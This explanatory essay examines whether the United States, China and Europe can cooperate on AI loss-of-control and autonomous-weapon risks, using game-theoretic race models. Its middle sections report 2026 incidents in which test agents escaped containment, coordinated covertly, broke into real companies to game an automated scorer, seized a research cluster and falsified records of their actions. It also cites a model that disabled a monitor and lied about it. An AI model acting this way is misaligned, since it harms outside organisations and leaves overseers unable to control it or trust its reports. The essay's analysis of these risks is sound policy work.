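# Can the United States, China and Europe cooperate on the most severe AI risks?

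## The risks, the competitors and what counts as cooperation

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is what governments do together to limit harm from AI systems, from setting up a telephone line between ministries to signing a treaty with inspectors. It became a regular subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when a summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park produced a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. Further cooperation depends mostly on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, and on the European Union, which builds few of them but regulates those that enter its market. The two risks that matter most here are that people lose control of an advanced AI system and that armies let machines choose whom to attack.

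A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company or institute that builds such models. A model at the frontier in one year may be ordinary two years later. Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can write prose, answer chemistry questions, produce computer code and, when connected to software tools, carry out tasks as an "agent" with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, reports that the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, a rough indication of how few organisations a rule on frontier models would have to cover.

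### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A chatbot that invents a court case acts against its developer's intentions, but this is not loss of control because the developer can withdraw the chatbot.

Published definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and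 found none, although California's Senate Bill 53 already requires frontier developers to report loss of control. In negotiations, two governments might both promise to prevent loss of control while one means a model that ignores a shutdown command for an hour and the other means a model that nobody can ever switch off.

Loss of control could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a model on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn a different lesson from the one they meant. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one could lead to loss of control if three conditions were all met. The system must be capable of getting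 round its overseers, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have given it the access and permissions to do damage. A system that can rent its own servers, for example, has more of that access than one that only answers customers' questions.

That is the active form. In the passive form, people hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer supervise them in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the case of someone who deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Most of the experimental research concerns cases of the active form that nobody intends.

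Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in the relevant areas. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experimental studies and called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but comes largely from artificial tests. The phrase is not a probability, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

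Both sets of evidence therefore predate the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model helped to contain the incident, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an essay from a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Because people contained it, the incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. But it is a real-world case of agents crossing a boundary, which the laboratory studies could not provide.

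A catastrophic event does enormous harm, in deaths or in damage to whole economies, but leaves people able to rebuild. An existential one permanently closes off humanity's future, whether through extinction or in some other way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats loss of control as catastrophic if regaining control would be "extremely costly" and existential if it would be "impossible". In the existential case, humanity might survive in a dystopia or at the margins of its own affairs, with no way back. Uuk and colleagues cite a related scale from earlier work, on which "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, while "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, but a government doesn't have to settle that question to want fewer catastrophes.

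### Autonomous weapons and misuse

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. As the Turkish broadcaster A News explains, a person switches the weapon on, and it then attacks using sensor data and a preset target description, so the person may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, though AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. States still disagree about where to draw the legal line.

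Loss of control is a failure that none of the rivals wants, so an agreement on it asks them to take more care. An agreement on autonomous weapons asks them to give up something that some of them do want, because defence ministries buy these weapons deliberately and a weapon that attacks its intended targets has worked. The usual objections to autonomous weapons concern whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants and weigh civilian harm as humanitarian law requires, and who is responsible when it gets this wrong. These objections apply even without an existential outcome. The two risks can overlap, for example if a weapon starts attacking the wrong people and its operators cannot recall it.

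Misuse is a separate risk, in which a criminal, a terrorist group or another hostile user does harm with an AI system that works as the user asks. The user might break into a power company's computers, for example, or get help with a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as lost jobs. Their categories don't cover weapons that states build for themselves.

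Xiao recommends these three categories as an agenda for talks between Washington and Beijing and considers misuse the most promising place to start. Xiao describes it as misuse "by nonstate actors", while Bengio and colleagues also count attackers with links to states. The narrower definition suits diplomacy because two governments can agree to act against terrorists far more easily than against their own intelligence services. But it omits a good part of the problem, and an agreement about terrorists would be only weak evidence that the same governments could agree about frontier models or weapons.

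### What the competitors bring

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading closed models, which users can reach only through the company's servers. Closed models are easier to regulate than downloadable ones because a single owner can change or withdraw them. So far the federal government has relied on promises from companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as voluntary the commitments on controls and audits that leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. American firms also design most of the chips that frontier models need, and Washington restricts their export to China.

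Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of their models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Xiao reports that people in Silicon Valley were shocked by how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models in 2026. Open weights complicate any later agreement because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall an open model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. China also has a large state apparatus, and companies take its notices seriously. When the national vulnerability database announced what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned the product internally.

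The European Union brings a large market and, in the AI Act, binding law that also covers foreign companies offering their models there. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. But the Union lacks frontier models. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues name as examples, five come from developers based in China, three from developers in the United States and one from an EU developer, the French company Mistral. The list is not a ranking, and newer models have since replaced several entries, but it suggests that the EU produces fewer prominent models than either country.

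### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, where others say AI. Trump announced the change to the United Nations General Assembly, and on 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), to carry it out. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. For now, it gives the term the meaning that US law already gives to "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. This definition is broad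 and would seem to include spam filters.

Researchers use almost the same word, superintelligence, for a hypothetical system whose abilities exceed those of humans in essentially every intellectual domain. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that nobody has demonstrated one. A scientist who wants to halt superintelligence and an American official who wants to promote super intelligence may therefore be talking about different things. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was talking about existing AI, not only a future superhuman machine, when he argued at the UN Security Council in September against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation.

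The order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, as Arnold & Porter note. It gave Kratsios until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Unless the legal definition changes, "SI" in an American government document means the same thing as "AI".

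### Five steps of cooperation

People who ask whether rivals can cooperate on AI often have quite different things in mind. "Can it work?" may have one answer for a warning line and another for a treaty, so the forms of cooperation need separating. In order of rising demand on a government, they are these:

1. Talking and warning. Officials meet, explain what worries them and tell each other of dangerous events. This sounds like a low bar, yet the United States and China held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then, as Xiao observed in September 2026, went more than two years without another. Xiao proposes to begin with emergency contact points between agencies, because a government that sees a false alarm or an unintended cyber action may have little time to tell an accident from an attack. An agreed line for such warnings is an incident channel. It requires no one to give up a model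 or a weapon, although a government that uses it may have to admit an embarrassing failure.

2. Parallel declarations. Each government announces what it will or will not do and owes the others nothing if it changes its mind. President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should ensure AI is "always under human control"; a matching American sentence would complete a pair. Xiao's idea of voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities belongs here too.

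3. Shared standards. The parties test models, classify risks and report incidents in the same way, so that a result from one country means something in another. Engineers then have to compare methods, and in doing so they reveal something about their models. They also need tests that work, which is a real obstacle. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests.

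4. Binding limits. States accept a legal duty not to build or do certain things. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980, has protocols of this kind on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, though none yet on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, and a single government can block a new protocol. A state that accepts a binding limit gives up an option while knowing that a rival might cheat.

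5. Binding limits with verification. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement without relying on its word. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases for this purpose. The equivalent for AI might mean opening data centres, or the models themselves, to outsiders whom the owner has every commercial and military reason to keep out.

Governments do not have to take these steps in order. States banned blinding lasers without setting up any inspections, and they can also repeat declarations for decades without going further. One can expect a working incident channel between Washington and Beijing and still doubt that either would let the other verify a limit on frontier models. The prospects for cooperation at a given step may also differ between the two risks, because an army that already relies on autonomous weapons has more to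 lose from a binding limit than from a shared way of testing models.

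## The argument that these risks need international agreement

The case for an international agreement on loss of control has four premises:

1. The harm could be catastrophic.
2. It would cross borders.
3. One state's safeguards do not protect it from AI systems that others build elsewhere.
4. Without an agreement, states will not take enough care.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that because some of the risks can cross borders, governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. Few people dispute that a software accident can spread abroad, but it is much harder to say how bad the accident could be and how careful states would be on their own.

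### Catastrophic harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models, with reduced safeguards, in computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The report concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked.

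According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and later took full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May.

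METR took no payment for the investigation, but its independence had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company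 that had no part in the test. In the third, a model broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. When the report was published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access, so for most of each run they treated real systems as part of the exercise. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, bypassed the controls meant to contain them, and in some of their written reasoning they described the attack as outside their assigned task.

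None of these cases involved a lasting loss of control or caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of a problem, and it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own or copying itself elsewhere. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A system trying to stay permanently out of reach would have posed a very different problem.

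METR found that the attack wound down before OpenAI noticed it, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small falsifications.

In February, Bengio and colleagues cited laboratory examples, such as a model that disabled a simulated monitor and then gave a false account of what it had done. They judged that current systems could not combine several such abilities over a long period in real-world settings. The July agents partly did this, for several days and against a real company.

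How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they already believed. Bengio and colleagues attribute experts' disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Those who think extinction is implausible argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The July incident weakens the more confident versions of the monitoring argument, because a leading developer had monitoring in place and still took more than a week to identify what its agents were doing. The incident is little evidence about whether a much more capable system would lack anything it needed to escape permanently.

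Surveys show how wide the disagreement is but don't settle it. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, cited a survey of nearly 3,000 AI researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects, and they answered before the current systems existed.

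Sceptics can fairly object that the whole risk is speculative, but Bengio says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several once purely theoretical concerns now have some empirical support. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further and called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Yet Bengio and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether today's behaviour would grow into loss of control. Waiting for better evidence could leave societies exposed, but acting early could commit them to measures that do not work. It seems reasonable to treat catastrophe as a real possibility whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. That possibility is enough to justify a modest precaution such as an incident channel, but a limit that eliminated a large part of a country's AI industry would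 need stronger grounds.

### Harm across borders

In written comments to an American advisory committee on AI, Bengio argued that monitoring has to be international because national borders do little to stop the internet, computer viruses or biological viruses. The malicious package in Anthropic's tests is a small example of how easily software spreads. It was publicly available for about an hour, and a security company with no connection to the tests happened to download it.

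The summer's reports show harm crossing from one company to another, but they do not establish that it crossed a national border. OpenAI is American and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and Anthropic did not name the countries of the three organisations it affected. But nothing about the incidents depended on where the victims were, so there is little reason to expect the next one to stay within one country.

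The argument is weaker for passive loss of control. If a government gradually handed its administration to AI systems that nobody could supervise, its own citizens would suffer first and perhaps most. Other countries would have reasons to worry, especially if the systems ran the armed forces or banks, but much of the damage would stay within that country.

### Systems built elsewhere

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Each developer has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. That leaves about a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster. The table shows what happens when one developer is much less careful than the others.

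| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one disaster in the year |
|---|---|
| All five at 1% | 4.9% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% |
| Four at zero, one at 10% | 10.0% |
| Four at 1%, one at 5% | 8.7% |

When one of five developers runs a 10% risk, the total risk rises to 13.5%. If the other four then halve their own risk, which might be very expensive, the total falls only to 11.8%. Even if they eliminated their risk, the total would still be 10%. Persuading the careless developer to halve its risk instead would bring the total down to 8.7%.

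The calculation assumes that accidents at different developers are independent. If the same hidden flaw could cause accidents at several developers at once, the combined chance would be lower than the table shows for the same individual risks. The calculation also treats every disaster as equally bad and leaves out the possibility that careful developers build tools that help contain a careless developer's accident.

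More importantly, the table doesn't show which country each developer is in. If the careless developer is in California, the United States can deal with it by passing a law. The calculation supports an international agreement only if some of the risk comes from developers that a government cannot regulate.

One objection is that domestic law could suffice because a few American firms develop the most advanced AI. This objection has force, since OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for all the incidents described above and American law could have covered both. Legislators have also begun to act on loss of control. Besides California's reporting rule, *The Loss of Control Playbook* mentions a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. A well-designed American law would probably reduce the risk sooner than a treaty,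 which could take years to negotiate.

Supporters of an agreement reply that the American lead will be too brief or too narrow to rely on. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) observed that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones within months. They expected export controls on chips to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. They also argued that a country with more chips cannot count on staying far ahead, because a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold improvement. OpenAI now expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July attack. OpenAI competes with those developers, so its forecast calls for some caution, but Kimi K3's closeness to the best American models makes it believable.

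American policy already has a gap of this kind. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, the Trump administration has created what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models, but it exempts Chinese open-weight models. Washington could end the exemption, but it would still have no control over what a Chinese company trains in China or who downloads the model in a third country.

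China could make much the same argument about American AI. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control. If so, the party has most reason to fear an American developer that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. The think tank infers this from the party's interest in staying in power, and Chinese officials may see the matter differently. But a government can consider foreign AI systems a threat without believing that the other country is uniquely reckless.

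### Care without an agreement

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) for a ban partly because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This helps to explain why governments might sign a treaty, but it also invites the objection that they don't need one, because every state already has reason to control its own systems. For example, the Chinese Communist Party would want to prevent an uncontrollable AI from causing chaos across China whatever Washington did, because that chaos could threaten its rule.

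One reply is that a state has reason to take some care, but less than its neighbours would like. In another invented example, a safeguard costs a country $30 billion a year and prevents an average of $100 billion in damage worldwide, including $20 billion at home. The safeguard is well worth its cost to the world as a whole, but a government that counts only its own losses will not pay for it. An agreement in which several countries adopt similar safeguards can leave all of them better off, because each gains from the others' spending.

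This reply works best for damage that is large but limited. As the harm approaches extinction, the losses at home become so great that even a selfish government should adopt the safeguard. If it doesn't, there must be some other reason, and its leaders may think the danger is remote or fear that caution will let a rival get ahead. The Center for American Progress quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissing a pause on 8 September by saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". If he believes this, an agreement that changed what China did could change what the United States is willing to do. The strength of this premise depends heavily on whether rivals really do gain by racing.

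A developer may also want to control a system and be unable to. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents off its own research cluster, but it failed. A treaty would not by itself have given its engineers better tools, though it might help governments share warnings and research. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could publish its work on keeping models under control even if China published nothing in return, because safer Chinese models would also make Americans safer. This would be a form of cooperation that needs no agreement. It is plausible that states will not take enough care on their own, but this supports a treaty only where voluntary steps would not be enough.

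### Defences instead of treaties

Another objection is that dangerous systems will exist abroad, but better defences can make their attacks fail. Such defences work against foreign companies, criminals and one's own badly supervised agents, and they need nobody else's consent. Anthropic's models got into organisations' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which the organisations could have fixed without consulting China. Automated security checks removed the malicious package from the public registry where the model had placed it. Brundage and Werner recommend that the American government pay for large-scale repairs to weaknesses in open-source code, which would protect users everywhere.

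For cyberattacks, this is probably more worthwhile than any treaty now in prospect, but it has limits. OpenAI's agents used flaws that the affected companies had not known about, and OpenAI concluded that safeguards must now work as fast as the agents do. An attacker may also need only one unrepaired system, so defenders have to repair very many, including those of hospitals and small firms with no security staff.

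Better cybersecurity would not protect people from a pathogen designed with an AI model's help. In the most severe scenarios, an AI system would be more capable than the people and software defending against it, so relying on defence would mean assuming that these scenarios will not happen. Defences that work well reduce the risk that an agreement has to deal with, but they may also need international cooperation. For example, a government that finds a flaw in widely used software has to decide whether to tell its rivals or keep it secret for its spies to use.

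### Autonomous weapons

The four premises fit autonomous weapons badly. The harm may fall on a few civilians at a checkpoint rather than on all of humanity, and the weapon crosses a border because someone sent it. A country's own safeguards do not protect it from an enemy's weapons, but the same is true of artillery.

The largest difference is in what each side gains by acting alone. In the five-developer example, everyone benefits if the careless developer becomes more cautious, including its rivals, who have no reason to want it more reckless. A government that makes its own frontier models safer therefore benefits even if no other government does the same. A government that gives up autonomous weapons alone may end up with a weaker army. Its generals will want to know that the other side has given them up too, and each side would be better off still if only the other did so. The issue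 is therefore mutual restraint. The reply that every state already wants to control its own weapons doesn't address this, because the people a state aims a weapon at gain very little from its being under control.

Even so, armies have their own reasons to reject a weapon that might attack their own soldiers or start a war by mistake, and they can test for those faults on their own. Brundage and Werner note that 58 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI by April 2025, and propose that the Pentagon back it with confidence-building measures. A shared standard like this may help prevent accidents, and it requires much less of a state than a promise to give up a reliable weapon that its enemy might keep.

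## Why rivals race, and when they would stop

Whether states take enough care without an agreement depends largely on what each gains by hurrying. In a race, each side expects to gain by being first, so it is tempted to spend less time on safety. Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. Their chances of getting out depend on how dangerous they believe the race is and how soon each would notice the other cheating.

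### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that only want to be safe can frighten one another into arming. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts, whatever the British intended. Promises of peace may not reassure other states, because no authority above the states can enforce them and a peaceful government cannot bind its successors.

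AI fits this description well. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that states are especially likely to threaten each other inadvertently when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. A foreign intelligence service that discovers a new frontier model learns little about how its owner will use it.

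Jervis thought that the dilemma was worst when leaders didn't understand it. A government that knows its own aims are defensive may assume that everyone else knows this too, and conclude that anyone who objects must be planning an attack. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation claiming that the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances, which Jervis thought helped to destroy Europe. An American who believes that Beijing wants dominance, not just safety, can therefore accept Jervis's account of the dilemma and still doubt that reassurance would help.

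Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises a common argument about AI as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. That argument also leaves out the possibility that neither side builds.

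### Two games

When two states each choose between care and speed, four outcomes are possible: both may be careful, both may race, or either may race alone. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, ask how each state ranks these outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer holding back together to racing each other. The best outcome for a state is to race while its rival holds back, and the worst is the reverse. If the states choose only once and cannot make a binding agreement, both race.

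In an assurance game, each state prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit should do the same, because anyone who stays behind gets nothing. Abraham and colleagues call the assurance game a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma.

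Diplomats may need only a convincing promise in an assurance game, because a state that trusts its rival to keep the promise has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it fully believes its rival's promise, so an agreement has to make cheating unprofitable.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are developing frontier models, and each can be Careful or Fast. The numbers here are invented. Winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that is Fast alone wins 80% of the time. Each state loses D points if there is a disaster, no matter who causes it. The chance of disaster is 2% if both are Careful, 12% if only one is Fast and 18% if both are Fast. A state's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times D.

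Let D be 200, so a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. Two Careful states then get 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46 points each, while a Fast state facing a Careful one gets 80 − 0.12 × 200 = 56. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival has an identical table.

| D = 200 | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 46 | −4 |
| Fast | 56 | 14 |

A state scores 10 points more by being Fast than by being Careful if its rival is Careful, and 18 more if its rival is Fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 14 points each, although each would get 46 if both were Careful.

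Now let D be 400.

| D = 400 | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 42 | −28 |
| Fast | 32 | −22 |

Choosing Careful is now 10 points better than choosing Fast if the rival is Careful, but Fast is still 6 points better if the rival is Fast. This is an assurance game, in which mutual care and mutual racing are both stable.

Which game the states are in depends on how the gain from speeding up compares with the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. Against a Careful rival, speeding up raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30 points. It also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.10 × D, which equals the gain when D is 300. Against a Fast rival, speeding up raises the chance of winning from 20% to 50%, which is also worth 30 points. But it adds only 6 percentage points of risk, because the rival has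 already made a disaster fairly likely, so the loss doesn't equal the gain until D reaches 500. The states are equally selfish whatever the value of D, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma when it is below 300 and an assurance game when it is between 300 and 500. Above 500, each is careful regardless of what the other does.

These boundaries depend on how much danger a second racer adds. Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. A country whose rival is already racing therefore loses nothing by racing too, so no level of danger can make caution the best choice both when the rival races and when it doesn't. They acknowledge that a different assumption would produce a different game.

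Suppose instead that two racers were much more dangerous than one, so that the chance of disaster with both Fast was 30%, not 18%. For D between about 167 and 300, a state would want to race against a Careful rival but back down against a Fast one. Game theorists call this Chicken. Jervis explains that each side then tries to convince the other it will never back down, such as by committing itself in advance or seeming irrational. Statements of resolve are therefore hard to interpret. For example, the US treasury secretary's remark that China won't pause fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits an assurance game in which one player lacks confidence in the other.

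### What each side believes

Let q be the probability, in a state's view, that its rival will be Careful. At D = 400, care gives the state an average of 42q − 28(1 − q) points, and speed gives 32q − 22(1 − q). Care is better when 10q is greater than 6(1 − q), which means when q is above 0.375. So care can be the better choice even if the state thinks its rival is somewhat more likely to choose speed.

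The required confidence falls quickly as the perceived danger rises, from about 64% at D = 350 to 17% at D = 450. Convincing a government that a disaster would be worse than it thought can therefore partly substitute for convincing it that its rival is trustworthy.

But both governments have to be convinced. Suppose one believes D is 200 and the other believes it is 400. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. If the more worried state knows its rival will be Fast, it races too, because it prefers −22 to −28. Each would have been better off, by its own estimate, if both had been careful. Even two states that both believe D is 400 will race if each thinks it sufficiently likely that the other believes 200. A gap of this size seems quite possible, since experts disagree about the danger by much more than a factor of two.

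A worried government might try to close the gap by sharing its evidence. Jervis advised a state that wants cooperation to stress or even exaggerate how much it would lose if both sides failed to cooperate. But a rival that knows this will discount the warning, particularly if it comes from a country that is ahead and would benefit if others slowed down. Evidence that the rival's own scientists can reproduce would probably be more persuasive.

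Published arguments over which game applies are largely about what governments fear. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it would increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first should then prefer to cooperate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from its makers', as a future one. Governments would therefore care more about relative capability than about safety.

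*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models national security with a formula in which a state's score is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so a state loses by slowing down alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND publication, concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to such a game could create the conditions for cooperation. The two results are compatible because only the second includes disaster. It is unclear whether leaders facing a rival today would give much weight to a disaster that might never happen, and the models can't settle that.

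Beliefs about a race can also help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. In the D = 400 game, repeated talk of racing could push q below 0.375, and the two states would then race even though both preferred mutual care.

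### Repeated play

Real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to what the other side did last year. This may allow restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two states play the D = 200 game every quarter, with quarterly payoffs. They agree to be Careful, and each will switch to Fast permanently if it detects the other cheating. This threat, known as a grim trigger, is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

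Two numbers determine whether the agreement holds. The first, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next quarter relative to this one, so if δ is 0.9, a point next quarter is worth 0.9 points now. The second, k, is the number of quarters before the rival detects cheating.

An honest state gets 46 points every quarter. A cheat gets 56 for k quarters and 14 in every quarter after that. Measured as shares of the whole weighted future, the k quarters before detection count for 1 − δ^k and all later quarters count for δ^k. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when

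46 ≥ 56(1 − δ^k) + 14δ^k,

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 10/42, or about 0.238. The 10 is what a cheat gains in each quarter before detection, and the 42 is the difference between successful cheating and mutual racing.

| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Longest detection time that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 quarters |
| 0.7 | 4 quarters |
| 0.5 | 2 quarters |

At δ = 0.9, the agreement survives even if cheating stays hidden for more than three years, but at δ = 0.5 the other side has to discover it within six months. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) identified the same two requirements in more general terms: states need a long "shadow of the future" and must be able to tell cooperation from cheating.

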